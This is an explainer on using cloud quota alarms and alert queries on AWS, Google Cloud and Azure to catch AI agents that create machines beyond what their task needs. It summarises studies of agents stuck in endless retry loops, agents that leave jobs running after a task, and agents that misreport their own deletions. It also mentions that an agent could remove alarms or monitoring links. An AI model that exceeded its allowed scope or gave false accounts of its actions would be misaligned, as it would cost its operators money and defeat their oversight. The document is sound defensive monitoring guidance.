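# Cloud quota alarms as early warning of runaway resource creation by AI agents

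## Agents that create cloud resources, and what a quota limits

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computing capacity over the internet. A customer can start a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) on request, and pays for it as long as it runs. Each provider also sets quotas, which limit how much of a resource one account, project or subscription may use. For example, a quota may limit the total number of processors its virtual machines have in one region. The providers report how much of each quota is in use, and a quota alarm notifies someone, or starts an action, when that use passes a threshold.

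An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result before choosing the next one. With the right permissions, an agent can start cloud machines as easily as an engineer can, and keep starting them when nobody is watching. Quota alarms, which are older than these agents, may reveal this within minutes.

### How an agent creates machines

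To create cloud resources, an agent needs an interface and credentials (a key or login that identifies the customer's account and carries its permissions). *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four interfaces: a programming library, typed commands, infrastructure templates and the provider's web portal. All four ultimately result in calls to the provider's API, the set of requests that its servers accept.

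They also built a prototype agent for each interface and gave it three jobs on Azure, from creating one machine to connecting three machines to a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them. The command-line agent succeeded every time, in 1.6 steps on average, and so did the template agent, in two. The agent that wrote Python against the library succeeded in two thirds of its trials, and the one that clicked through the web portal succeeded in a third and needed 46 steps. These prototypes ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are out of date, but the reason for the gap still holds. An agent in a web portal has to repeat its clicks for every machine, while an agent that writes code writes much the same program however many machines it requests.

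The number of machines is often a single figure in a request. According to AWS's *maxCount* reference page, the field for the largest number of machines to launch accepts any value from 1 up to the account's quota for that type of machine in the region. A single figure can also set the number in a template, which is a file that describes the infrastructure a customer wants. A tool such as Terraform compares the template with what exists and sends the requests needed to make up the difference. Some templates are full programs. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write infrastructure code, uses an AWS toolkit in which the author can write loops and conditions in Python or TypeScript. If a loop creates machines, an error in its bound produces the wrong number of them. Testing can also create real resources by accident. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) criticised an earlier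 benchmark for this persistent risk, which came from its constant contact with the provider's API.

### Why mistakes persist

Runaway provisioning means that an agent creates cloud resources well beyond what its task needs, or leaves them running, without anyone having decided that it should. Much of the research on runaway agents measures wasted model calls and time rather than machines, so the evidence here is partly indirect, but the mechanisms are similar enough for the findings to apply.

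Retries are one way an agent can create resources by mistake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that a provider's error messages arrive late and are ambiguous, so the caller has to guess whether its information was stale, a quota had run out or another operation was still in progress. In their example, one agent tries to delete a machine while another tries to replace it, and the first keeps retrying until it has destroyed the replacement. Blindly retrying a launch can also cost money, because if the first request succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the second may buy another machine.

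The retries may never end. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. Common agent frameworks offer limits on the number of turns, but developers leave them out or set them where they don't cover the path that repeats. Hou and colleagues excluded infrastructure exhaustion from their search, so none of the 68 is a documented case of runaway machine creation, but a similar loop around a launch command would cause it.

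Parallel work adds another difficulty, because an agent can split its task among sub-agents and each part may look reasonable by itself. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overspent on model calls, and traced 11 entries in the catalogue to sub-agents spending from one budget at the same time. When Khan reproduced this in a test, the unguarded program overspent in all 30 runs, while a version with a properly locked counter never did. Sub-agents that launch machines also draw on a shared pool, and Li and colleagues list the regional processor quota among the things that otherwise independent agents conflict over.

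An agent may also request more than it needs. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) reports that an agent misjudged how long its work would take on a GPU, a chip used to train and run AI models, and reserved more GPU time than it used. The experiment had a budget of just under 12 GPU-hours, and the software counted each reservation against that budget as the number of GPUs multiplied by the seconds they were reserved.

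Finally, agents can leave processes running after a task should have ended. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a monitoring task produced two endless shell loops and a message-relay task produced a scheduled job with no end date, though both tasks were meant to be short. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) also described agents that continued after reaching their goal. A forgotten machine is billed at its full price every hour, which is far more than a forgotten loop adds to the bill for a machine that is already running.

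*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classifies 6,623 failures that users reported on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. In 15.4% of them, the agent kept running without making progress, and in another 9.1% it used far more resources than the task warranted. Both types belong to a broader category that also includes stopping too early, and that category's share of reports rose over the period. These percentages cover all kinds of resources, and they do not measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them. Two other findings matter more for alarms. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. In addition, 10.3% of the Reddit reports concerned agents that misreported their own actions, which is a reason to rely on the provider's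 count of machines, which does not depend on what the agent remembers or reports, rather than on an agent's statement that it has deleted them.

### What a quota limits

An allocation quota limits how much of a resource a customer can hold at one time. A rate quota limits how many requests a customer can make in a given period, such as a minute. Google Cloud also has a third type, which limits how many long operations can be in progress at once, but it matters less here.

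AWS and Azure count most of their machine quotas, including those for GPU machines, in vCPUs (virtual processors). An AWS quota covers one family of machines, or a few related families, in one account and one region. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives the example of a quota of 256 vCPUs for standard machines, which allows 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each or 16 machines with 16 each. The edition of that guide for AWS's Chinese regions lists default quotas of 5 vCPUs for standard machines and 0 for the GPU families. A GPU quota of zero is better protection than any alarm because it prevents an agent in that account from starting a GPU machine.

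Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* explains that a new Azure virtual machine must fit within both the total quota for the region and the quota for the machine's family, and that both quotas belong to a single subscription. Most Google Cloud quotas apply to a project and may be global, regional or zonal (a zone is a subdivision of a region).

Quota utilization is current usage as a percentage of the quota, and the unused remainder is the headroom. Microsoft's sample output shows 29 vCPUs in use out of a regional quota of 100, a utilization of 29%. Providers differ in what they count as usage. AWS excludes stopped machines but includes reserved capacity, even when it is unused. Azure still counts machines that the customer has shut down and released, and Google Cloud counts both running and non-running machines towards its quota on the number of machines. Utilization on AWS therefore reflects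 what is running now more closely than it does on the other two.

A request that would exceed an allocation quota fails. In Google Cloud's example, a project has a quota of 100 machines and already contains 99 when a user requests ten more. Google Cloud refuses the request, even though the project has room for one more machine. To create all ten, the user has to delete machines or obtain a higher quota. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* describes the same rule for vCPUs. The allowance under a rate quota returns when the period resets, but rate quotas are poor protection against runaway provisioning. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes AWS's limits on the calls that an account makes in each region, but one call can create 32 machines.

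When a quota blocks a request for a new machine, the machines that already exist are unaffected. The refusal also may not stop the agent, which may retry or try elsewhere. Usage in one region does not reduce a regional quota in another, so an agent with permission to launch in any region may find all of another region's quotas unused.

### Burn rate and total spend

The burn rate is the money spent per hour by the resources now running. A compute quota puts a ceiling on it. If Q is the quota in vCPUs and p the highest hourly price per vCPU among the machines that the quota covers, then

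burn rate ≤ p × Q

and the total cost of machines that run for T hours is

total cost ≤ p × Q × T.

The quota limits Q but not T. Suppose a vCPU costs 5 cents an hour. Using the full AWS quota of 256 vCPUs then costs $12.80 an hour. If someone notices after two hours, the loss is $25.60. If no one notices for 30 days, it is $9,216, even though the agent never exceeded its quota. The GPU experiment described above limited the number of GPUs multiplied by time, which does bound the total.

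The ceiling on the burn rate can also be higher than the formula gives. It has to be added up over every region and machine family the agent can use, so ten regions with the same quota would allow $128 an hour. Q can also rise, because AWS automatically raises the quotas for these machines in line with usage, and Google Cloud offers an adjuster that requests increases as a project approaches its limit. An automatic system has no obvious way to tell runaway usage from the growth of a business.

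An alarm can therefore change only T. It is useful because the machines can be stopped hours or days sooner than they otherwise would be. It does not lower the burn rate at the moment it fires or recover money already spent.

### An alarm built for the opposite purpose

Cloud providers present quotas partly as protection for the customer. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) listed unexpected excessive provisioning first among the things limits guard against, and AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* still calls quotas "operational guardrails" against accidentally provisioning more than needed. Microsoft also cites mistaken consumption as a reason for quotas. Google Cloud puts more emphasis on fairness between customers and avoiding overload.

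The alarms came from a different concern, which was that customers would run into the guardrail while growing. When AWS (2019) introduced its usage metrics and the alarms on them, it offered them as a way to manage quotas proactively. AWS's *Service Quotas and Amazon CloudWatch alarms* is more specific: an alarm can tell customers that they need to request an increase. For Azure, rmmartins (2025), in *Azure Quota Alerts (Preview)*, a post on a Microsoft blog for startups, recommended quota alerts so that deployments would not suddenly fail. (One reader did reply that he had started on Azure without such settings and had lost control of his budget, so the connection with cost has occurred to customers.)

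A capacity planner reads an alarm at 80% utilization as a sign that the quota is too small, while someone worried about a runaway agent reads the same alarm as a sign that usage may be too large. The two readings call for opposite responses. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* advises customers to consider automatically requesting an increase as they approach a limit. This is sensible for a business with more customers than it expected, but with a runaway agent in the account, it raises the maximum rate of spending just as the old quota was about to limit it.

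### From launch to action

An alarm saves money only after five steps. First, the agent launches a resource. Second, the provider records the new usage in a usage metric, which is a series of readings over time. Third, a rule compares the latest reading with a threshold. In AWS's *Visualizing your service quotas and setting alarms*, the rule compares the usage metric with the current value of the quota. Fourth, if the reading is over the threshold, the monitoring service sends a notification, such as an email or a signal to another program. Fifth, a person or a program stops the machines from costing money.

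Delay can occur at each step, and every hour of delay adds an hour of spending at the burn rate. The detection delay is the time from the launch that crosses the threshold to the arrival of the notification. It depends on how often the provider takes its readings and how often the rule runs. The response delay is the time from the notification until the machines stop costing money, and it depends on the customer's own arrangements. AWS's *REL01-BP04 Monitor and manage quotas* lists having an alarm without a planned response as a common mistake.

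## How AWS measures quota use and turns it into an alarm

AWS publishes its usage metrics through CloudWatch, the service customers use to graph the state of their systems and set alarms. Creating one quota alarm takes a few minutes, but covering a whole account takes much more work because AWS sets separate quotas for each region and each group of machine types, and some quotas have no usage metric.

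### What the usage metrics count

CloudWatch keeps usage metrics in a namespace called AWS/Usage. According to AWS's *CloudWatch usage metrics* (2025), AWS collects them every minute. ResourceCount is the number of resources in use, so it corresponds to an allocation quota. CallCount is the number of times the account has called a particular API operation, so it corresponds to a rate quota.

If an agent starts 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each in a single call, CallCount rises by 1 and ResourceCount by 256, so an alarm for runaway provisioning should use ResourceCount. CallCount is better for spotting an agent that repeats a call in a loop. It also covers many more services, because AWS publishes it for most operations that CloudTrail, its log of account activity, can record.

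Each usage metric has labels, called dimensions, that specify what it counts. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* gives their values for EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines (which AWS calls instances). For every group of machines, Service is "EC2", Type is "Resource" and Resource is "vCPU". The fourth dimension, Class, identifies the group.

Each class name combines a machine family with a way of paying. G/OnDemand and P/OnDemand cover the two main GPU families, whose type names begin with G and P. Standard/OnDemand covers ordinary machines, whose type names begin with A, C, D, H, I, M, R, T or Z. The other three classes are F (machines with reprogrammable chips), Inf (machines with AWS's own chips for running AI models) and X (machines with very large memory).

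AWS charges a fixed price per second for an on-demand machine until the customer stops it. A spot machine runs on AWS's spare capacity at a lower price, and AWS can take it back. Spot machines have their own quotas, so an agent that has exhausted its on-demand GPU quota may still be able to start spot GPU machines. The six EC2 classes that AWS lists are all on-demand, but AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes CloudWatch alarms for spot quotas as well. For Fargate, a service that runs software containers, AWS lists both Standard/OnDemand and Standard/Spot, and any spot classes for EC2 probably follow the same pattern.

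A customer can check whether a quota has a usage metric by running the command get-service-quota. The record it returns may include a UsageMetric field, which gives the metric's name, its dimensions and the recommended statistic. In AWS's example, an account has a quota of 1,920 vCPUs for standard on-demand machines, and the field lists the metric ResourceCount with the class Standard/OnDemand. If the record has no UsageMetric field, there is no usage metric to build the alarm on.

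AWS counts an on-demand machine towards its quota only once it is running, not while it is starting. A spot quota also includes open requests, so its utilization can rise before any machine exists, and can stay high for a while if someone terminates the machines without cancelling the requests. An unused capacity reservation counts towards the on-demand quota, but AWS describes the metric as a count of running resources, so it is unclear whether a reservation changes the metric. If an agent can reserve capacity, it is worth testing whether it does.

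### From a count to a percentage

CloudWatch lets a customer give a metric a short name, such as m1, and use it in a formula. The function SERVICE_QUOTA(m1) returns the current quota for whatever m1 counts. Quota utilization is therefore

m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100.

If the account has 56 vCPUs in use out of a quota of 64, the result is 87.5.

With the function, nobody has to edit the alarm when the quota changes, but this is also a weakness for detecting runaway provisioning. If AWS automatically raises the quota from 64 to 128 vCPUs while an agent is running 56, utilization drops to 43.75%, and an alarm set at 80% returns to normal even though the agent is still spending money at the same rate. A second alarm on m1 alone, with a fixed number of vCPUs as its threshold, does not have this problem.

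The formula is also meaningless while a GPU quota is at its default of zero, so the time to create the alarm is when someone raises the quota.

### A complete alarm for GPU machines

Suppose a team has a quota of 64 vCPUs for G machines in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and its agent uses machines with 8 vCPUs each. The following settings produce a working alarm.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
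| Region | US East (N. Virginia) | The quota and its usage metric belong to this region |
| Metric m1 | AWS/Usage, ResourceCount | It counts what is running, not how many calls the agent made |
| Dimensions | Service: EC2; Type: Resource; Resource: vCPU; Class: G/OnDemand | Together they select on-demand G machines |
| Statistic | Maximum | It keeps the highest reading in each period |
| Period | 1 minute | AWS collects the metric every minute |
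| Expression | m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100 | It converts vCPUs into quota utilization |
| Threshold type | Static | The limit stays the same whatever the agent did last week |
| Condition | Greater than 80 | This is the figure in AWS's own example |
| Datapoints to alarm | 1 out of 1 | One high reading is enough, since the machines already cost money |
| Missing data | Treat as good | A family with no running machines may produce no readings |
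| Notification | An SNS topic, when the state becomes "In alarm" | Without it, the alarm changes state and nobody hears of it |
| Name | gpu-g-ondemand-us-east-1 | The recipient can see at once where to look |

With six machines running, utilization is 75% and the alarm does not go off. The seventh machine raises utilization to 87.5% and triggers the notification. The agent can then start only one more machine.

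The wrong statistic can distort the usage that the alarm measures. If someone later lengthens the period to five minutes and selects Sum, CloudWatch adds up five readings of the same machines. Two machines with 16 vCPUs in total would then appear as 80 vCPUs and 125% utilization. Over a long period, Average understates a sudden launch because it includes the quiet minutes before it.

SNS is AWS's message service, and a topic is a list of recipients, which can include email addresses and programs. An email address receives nothing until its owner confirms the subscription. The notification is also the easiest setting to miss. AWS's procedure for creating the alarm in CloudWatch includes choosing a topic, but the shorter procedure, on the quota's own page in the Service Quotas console, covers only a threshold and a name. A customer who uses the shorter procedure has to add the notification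 separately in CloudWatch.

CloudWatch lists only metrics with recent data, so the metric for a family the account has never used, such as G/OnDemand, may be missing until the first machine of that family has run. A customer can still create the alarm before the agent's first launch by using a command or template and typing in the metric's dimensions.

### How many alarms an account needs

The alarm above covers one family, in one region, under one way of paying. It gives no warning if the agent starts P machines, spot machines or machines in Ohio. Full coverage of an account requires about

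regions enabled × machine classes

alarms. EC2 has ten on-demand quotas and eight spot quotas that it counts in vCPUs, which makes 18 classes in each region. An account with 17 regions enabled would need 306 alarms. With only the six classes that AWS documents for the usage metric, the number is 102, and with only on-demand G and P machines it is 34.

These figures overstate the work, because a quota of zero needs no alarm. Under the defaults AWS lists, a new account can start only standard machines, up to 5 vCPUs on demand and 5 on spot in each region. Those small quotas still matter, because across 17 regions they add up to 170 vCPUs, which would cost $8.50 an hour, or $6,120 over 30 days, at the 5 cents per vCPU per hour assumed earlier. The real figure would be somewhat lower because spot machines are cheaper. In a region without an alarm, CloudWatch still records the machines, but nobody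 receives a notification. Denying the agent permission to launch anything outside the one or two regions it needs may be simpler than setting alarms in all the others.

A customer can generate hundreds of alarms from a template with a loop, but somebody still has to add new regions and remove alarms that no longer apply. The open-source script awslimitchecker was developed partly in response to this problem. Its documentation says that using one alarm per limit "cannot easily scale" to hundreds of limits, and the script instead queries usage and limits directly.

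Another way to reduce the number of alarms is to use Metrics Insights, CloudWatch's query language. AWS's *Alarming at scale* recommends it because one alarm can use a single query to cover up to 10,000 metrics. A query over all the vCPU classes in a region could replace as many as 18 alarms. It would return vCPU counts, so the simplest threshold is a fixed number of vCPUs rather than a percentage of each quota. AWS allows 200 alarms of this type per account in each region and does not raise that limit on request.

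### Several accounts

Companies often give each team or project its own AWS account, which multiplies the number of alarms again. At 306 alarms per account, ten accounts would need 3,060. AWS's *Monitor across accounts and Regions* compares the three AWS features for monitoring across accounts.

Cross-account observability lets one monitoring account hold quota alarms for the metrics in many linked source accounts. AWS's *CloudWatch cross-account observability* lists a maximum of 100,000 source accounts and no extra charge for metrics. If a company sets up the links through AWS Organizations, which groups its accounts, new accounts are linked automatically.

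Keeping the alarm in a separate monitoring account is safer as well as more convenient. An agent with broad permissions in its own account could delete an alarm there, by accident or otherwise, but not one in a monitoring account it can't access. The protection is incomplete because the source account controls its link to the monitoring account, so an agent with enough permissions could remove the link.

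Cross-account observability works only within a region, so a company that operates in 17 regions needs links and alarms in all 17. An alarm in the monitoring account's Virginia region cannot cover a launch in São Paulo. The second feature, a console that switches between accounts and regions, shows metrics from all of them, but a person has to check it.

The third feature may solve the regional problem, but it is unclear whether it covers quota usage. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch now supports cross-account metrics centralization* (2026) announced in June that customers could copy metrics from many accounts and regions into one destination and set alarms there. AWS's *Cross-account cross-Region metrics centralization* lists three supported types of metric, all of which customers or their software send to CloudWatch. The list does not include metrics that AWS's own services publish, such as those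 in AWS/Usage, but the same page also says the feature copies all metrics from the source accounts.

A customer should therefore check that the usage metrics arrive, and that SERVICE_QUOTA works on the copies, before deleting any regional alarms. If the metrics do not arrive, a small program in each region could calculate the utilization and publish it as a custom metric, which AWS does copy. However, that program could also fail unnoticed.

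### Quotas without a usage metric

AWS introduced the link between usage metrics and quotas in 2019 for six services. The CloudWatch guide for its Chinese regions now lists 17, including EC2, Fargate, DynamoDB (a database service) and SageMaker AI (for training and running models). The list does not include RDS (managed databases), Lambda (short programs that run on request) or EKS (clusters of containers). All three publish call counts, so a customer can see that an agent is making many requests to them. But if an agent creates one large database after another, there may be no ResourceCount to compare with the quota.

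EC2 also has gaps, since four of its ten on-demand quotas (DL, Trn, HPC and High Memory) have no counterpart among the six documented classes. DL and Trn machines carry chips made for training AI models, so they are among the more expensive things an agent could plausibly start. AWS's list of classes may be out of date, which is another reason to check the UsageMetric field. The Service Quotas console also shows whether a quota supports an alarm, because it offers one only on the pages of quotas that do.

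AWS's *GetQuotaUtilizationReport* (2026) describes a report that lists an account's quotas across all services, from highest to lowest utilization. After a customer requests the report, AWS takes several seconds to generate it and keeps it for 15 minutes. A scheduled program could request the report and compare each quota's utilization with a threshold, so the customer wouldn't need a separate alarm for each quota.

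### Trusted Advisor's limit checks

Trusted Advisor is an older AWS service that inspects an account and recommends improvements. About 50 of its checks compare usage with a quota, and each turns yellow at 80% and red at 100%. These checks fill some gaps in the usage metrics. More than a dozen concern RDS, including the number of databases and their total storage, and others cover disks and load balancers. They add little for virtual machines, with one check for on-demand machines and none for spot.

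The main weakness of these checks is delay. AWS warns that quota and usage data can take up to 24 hours to reflect a change, so a runaway agent could work for a full day before its databases appear in the checks. The checks are still useful for resources that no usage metric covers, particularly those that somebody forgot to delete.

Access to the checks depends on the customer's support plan. Customers on the free Basic plan and the Developer plan can see all the limit checks in the console, but AWS does not update them automatically (AWS, 2025). A program needs API access to read the results, which requires Business Support+ or a higher plan. Business Support+ costs at least $29 a month per account, according to the consultancy Towards the Cloud, which also notes that AWS will discontinue the Developer plan on January 1, 2027, except in its US government regions.

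Before the 2019 metrics, customers set quota alarms on a metric called ServiceLimitUsage, which AWS describes in *Monitoring Service Limits with Trusted Advisor and Amazon CloudWatch*. The metric was available to customers with Business or Enterprise support, and Trusted Advisor updated it once a week unless someone requested a refresh. The article's example alarm fires at 60% of the on-demand limit, lower than the 80% in the current guide.

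### Quota Monitor and its replacement

Quota Monitor for AWS is a set of templates that a customer installs to collect both kinds of data in one place. One template creates a hub in a monitoring account, and others set up the accounts to be monitored. In each monitored account, a scheduled program looks up which quotas have usage metrics, reads the metrics from CloudWatch and sends the results to the hub. The hub labels each quota OK below 80%, WARN from 80% to 99% and ERROR at 100%, and sends alerts by email or Slack.

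This removes the need to create an alarm for every quota. AWS's *Quotas* states that the solution covers 50 Trusted Advisor checks and every quota with usage monitoring in CloudWatch, and that it adds new ones as AWS makes them available. The solution cannot cover a quota that neither source measures. The Trusted Advisor part runs only in Northern Virginia or one of the government regions, refreshes its data every 24 hours and needs a paid support plan. The CloudWatch part has none of these restrictions. AWS estimates that the hub costs about $11 a month.

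AWS is retiring Quota Monitor in December 2026. Existing installations will continue to work, but customers will have to maintain them. AWS suggests replacing it with Service Quotas Automatic Management, which needs no installation. Its thresholds are fixed at 80% and 95%, and it covers resource quotas in only some services.

The replacement is also slower than a CloudWatch alarm. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* gives a typical delay of up to an hour after usage reaches a threshold. Wittig (2026) found in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* that the service took one to three hours to detect that an account had reached a quota. The notification he received recommended reviewing usage and growth and requesting a higher quota if necessary. Customers who want only a warning should choose NotifyOnly, because NotifyAndAdjust also requests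 an increase automatically.

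## How Google Cloud and Azure measure quota use and raise alerts

Much of the work on AWS is creating separate alarms in every region, but on Google Cloud and Azure one rule can cover many regions and quotas. Google Cloud publishes quota figures in two formats, so a rule that seems to cover everything can miss the newest machines. On Azure, a rule reads the figures through an identity and doesn't work unless that identity has its own permission.

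### Two sets of metrics on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's monitoring service is Cloud Monitoring, and its equivalent of an alarm is an alerting policy. A policy has at least one condition and a notification channel, such as an email address.

Google Cloud's *Chart and monitor quota metrics* explains that some quotas, called consumer quotas, share one set of metrics across all services. The quota_metric label identifies each quota. For example, compute.googleapis.com/disks_total_storage is the quota on total disk storage in Compute Engine, Google Cloud's virtual machine service. Four of the shared metrics are useful for detecting runaway resource creation.

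| Metric | What it records | Use against runaway provisioning |
|---|---|---|
| quota/allocation/usage | How much of an allocation quota is in use | The top half of the utilization ratio |
| quota/limit | The quota itself | The bottom half of the ratio |
| quota/exceeded | Whether a request failed because it would have exceeded a quota | A sign that the agent has reached the limit |
| quota/rate/net_usage | Requests counted against a rate quota | A sign that the agent is repeating a call |

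The last of these resembles CallCount on AWS, but Google Cloud also labels it with the API method, such as disks.list, so a chart can show which method an agent keeps calling.

A policy on quota/exceeded is the easiest to create because it needs no percentage threshold. In Google Cloud's example, a single error within a minute raises an alert. By then the agent has already hit the limit, so this is a poor early warning. However, it still works when a project's GPU quota is zero. Utilization can't be calculated in that case, but an agent's attempt to start a GPU machine still produces an error.

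Other quotas have their own metrics, which Google Cloud calls resource-specific. They usually come in groups of three, with names ending in usage, limit and exceeded. For instance, the quota on machines per private network has the metric compute.googleapis.com/quota/instances_per_vpc_network/usage and a label for the network. A query for consumer quotas returns none of these metrics.

A customer can find out which format a quota uses by adding the "Monitored resource" column on the Quotas & System Limits page in the Google Cloud console. If the column is empty for a quota, it is a consumer quota. The same page can show the exact quota and limit names required in a query.

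Some services publish neither kind of metric. Google Cloud's *Set up quota alerts and monitoring* names App Engine, which runs web applications, and Cloud SQL, which runs managed databases. As with RDS on AWS, an agent could therefore create databases without triggering a quota alert. For quotas that do have metrics, the guide describes a shortcut, the "Create usage alert" command beside each entry on the quotas page. The command works only for quotas that belong to a project and covers one quota at a time.

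### The ratio for CPUs, term by term

A customer can cover several quotas or regions in one policy by writing the condition in PromQL, a query language for time series. Google Cloud recommends PromQL for any alert based on a ratio. The form-based editor in Google Cloud can only compare usage with a fixed number, which is still useful for a second alert, as on AWS.

One of Google Cloud's examples raises an alert when CPU use in any region passes 75% of the quota. Its structure is:

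```
(
  max by (project_id, quota_metric, location) (USAGE)
  /
  min by (project_id, quota_metric, location) (LIMIT)
) > 0.75
```

USAGE stands for the readings from quota/allocation/usage with the labels monitored_resource="consumer_quota" and service="compute.googleapis.com". This selection still covers every Compute Engine allocation quota with recorded usage, including those for disks and network addresses.

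LIMIT stands for a selection from quota/limit with the same two labels and a third, limit_name="CPUS-per-project-region", which restricts the query to CPUs. The third label appears only in the lower half because the usage metric has no limit_name label. A quota can have several limits, such as 100 calls per minute and 1,000 per day, but it has only one count of the customer's usage.

With "max by", Cloud Monitoring groups usage readings by project, quota and location and keeps the highest in each group. With "min by", it groups the limits the same way and keeps the lowest. If a group has more than one reading or limit, this gives the highest possible ratio of usage to limit, so any error makes the alert fire too early.

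The division then matches each usage figure with the limit for the same project, quota and location. PromQL drops disk usage because LIMIT contains only CPU limits. The "> 0.75" condition keeps only results above 75%. Each remaining result raises an alert, and its labels identify the project and region.

Suppose a project has a quota of 72 CPUs in each of two regions, with 60 in use in us-central1 and 12 in us-east1. The ratios of usage to quota are 0.83 and 0.17. Only us-central1 exceeds the alert threshold, so the alert identifies the region where the agent is working. The query covers a third region as soon as the agent launches a machine there.

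Despite its general name, the CPUS quota in this example covers only two machine families, E2 and N1. Most other families have separate quotas, so an agent could use up the N2 quota, N2_CPUS, without changing this ratio. Removing the limit_name label widens the query to all of Compute Engine's consumer quotas, and Google Cloud also provides a version that covers every service.

Even the widest version may miss newer machine families such as N4, C4 and C4D, because they use a quota called CPUS_PER_VM_FAMILY, which has resource-specific metrics. Google Cloud still lists those metrics as alpha, an early test stage, so a customer should check that they return data before relying on them.

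The quota on the number of machines is no substitute, because Compute Engine automatically sets it to ten times the regular CPU quota. If the CPU quota is 100, an agent could exhaust it by running 25 machines with 4 CPUs each, while using only 2.5% of the project's quota of 1,000 machines.

Quotas can also move from one format to the other. Google Cloud's *View and manage local SSD quota* describes such a change for fast disks attached directly to a machine. Google Cloud replaced a single total quota with one for each machine family, and customers had to update their alerts by hand. An alert on the old metric could stop working without anyone noticing, so alerts are worth testing from time to time.

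### Adapting the ratio to GPUs

Google Cloud has a separate quota for each GPU model and counts the GPUs themselves rather than the vCPUs of the machines that contain them. This makes a GPU alert easier to interpret. The alert is also necessary, because several families of GPU machines, including G2, G4, A3 and A4, have no CPU quota. An agent could start as many G2 machines as its GPU quota allows without changing the usage ratio of any CPU quota.

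For some newer GPU models, including the L4 and H100, Google Cloud publishes the resource-specific metric gpus_per_gpu_family, whose gpu_family label identifies the model. To use this metric, the CPU query needs new metric names, a new monitored resource, and gpu_family in the grouping. The following version raises an alert when usage exceeds 80% of the quota.

```
(
  max by (project_id, limit_name, location, gpu_family) (
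    {"compute.googleapis.com/quota/gpus_per_gpu_family/usage",
     monitored_resource="compute.googleapis.com/Location"}
  )
  /
  min by (project_id, limit_name, location, gpu_family) (
    {"compute.googleapis.com/quota/gpus_per_gpu_family/limit",
     monitored_resource="compute.googleapis.com/Location"}
  )
) > 0.8
```

Here both metrics have a limit_name label, so the query can compare each usage figure with its own limit without filtering by name. A customer who wants only the regional quota can filter both halves of the query by Google Cloud's name for it, GPUS-PER-GPU-FAMILY-per-project-region.

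If a region has a quota of eight L4 GPUs and six are in use, the ratio is 0.75 and no alert is raised. A seventh GPU raises the ratio to 0.875. If the agent also has a quota for H100s, the query calculates that ratio separately, so a surge in L4 use is still visible when the H100 quota is unused.

This family quota does not cover older models, including the T4, V100 and A100, which each have their own quota, such as NVIDIA_T4_GPUS. The CPU query works for these quotas if the customer replaces the limit name. For T4s, the limit name is probably NVIDIA-T4-GPUS-per-project-region, by analogy with the CPU quota, but the quotas page will show the exact spelling.

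Google Cloud offers no standard quota for the most powerful GPU models, the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300. Customers can instead have committed-use quotas, where they promise to pay for a fixed period, or preemptible quotas, which apply to spot machines. Those are the quotas to monitor if an agent has access to these GPUs.

Preemptible quotas can also create a gap in alert coverage for ordinary models. In a project that has never requested a preemptible quota, spot machines count towards the standard quota, so an alert on that quota covers them. Once Google Cloud grants a preemptible quota, spot machines use only that, and the original alert covers only standard machines. Whoever requests a preemptible quota should add an alert for it at the same time.

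A simpler alert, on the total number of GPUs, can cover many of these cases. New Google Cloud accounts and projects have a quota called "GPUs (all regions)", which limits the total across all GPU types. If it is set to eight, an agent cannot hold 80 GPUs by using eight in each of ten regions, which also lowers the maximum rate at which it can spend money. An alert on this quota is a good first choice, and the query by GPU model can then show what the agent is running.

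The CPU and GPU quotas count only running machines and reservations, unlike the quota on the number of machines. Their usage ratios therefore follow current spending about as closely as the equivalent AWS figures do, except that a reservation raises them even when unused.

If a team joins its CPU and GPU queries with "or" in one policy, each ratio needs its own threshold, because PromQL applies ">" before "or". One of Google Cloud's examples for rate quotas joins two ratios but has only one "> 0.8", after the second. Under PromQL's usual rules, the first ratio would raise an alert at any level of use.

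### Two incidents at Coop

Coop, a Norwegian retailer, monitors about 300 Google Cloud projects. Its June 2026 engineering account, *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects*, shows how the two formats can cause an experienced team to make mistakes.

In May 2026, one of Coop's networks exceeded a quota on dynamic routes, the paths a network learns automatically from its neighbours. Google Cloud dropped some of the routes without an alert. Traffic for the company's own data centres went to the public internet instead and was lost, and a couple of production services failed. The engineers took a long time to find the cause because nothing indicated a quota problem. They found the status "DROPPED" in the cloud router's output, raised the quota and synchronised the routes again.

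In the other incident, disk storage for Coop's container clusters grew from 900 GB to its limit of 1,000 GB during a software update. Nobody noticed until new workloads failed to start. An alert at 80% would have fired before the update began, since usage was already at 90%.

Neither incident involved an AI agent or an unexpected bill, and both are cases of the problem that quota alerts were designed for. They still show that automated processes can exhaust a quota while everyone assumes somebody would have been told. The routing incident also shows that a provider does not always enforce a quota by rejecting the request. When a launch exceeds a quota, the agent receives an error, but here the provider accepted the configuration and discarded part of it.

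Coop had not been using Google Cloud's quota alerts, which its engineers blame on the two quota formats, consumer and resource-specific. One PromQL query can match all consumer quotas, including those for services the company adopts later, but it would have missed the routing quota, which was resource-specific. Coop counted more than 370 resource-specific metrics across 28 services. No single pattern covers them all, because each has its own name and labels, such as a network for one quota and a cluster for another, and a ratio of usage to limit has to match those labels.

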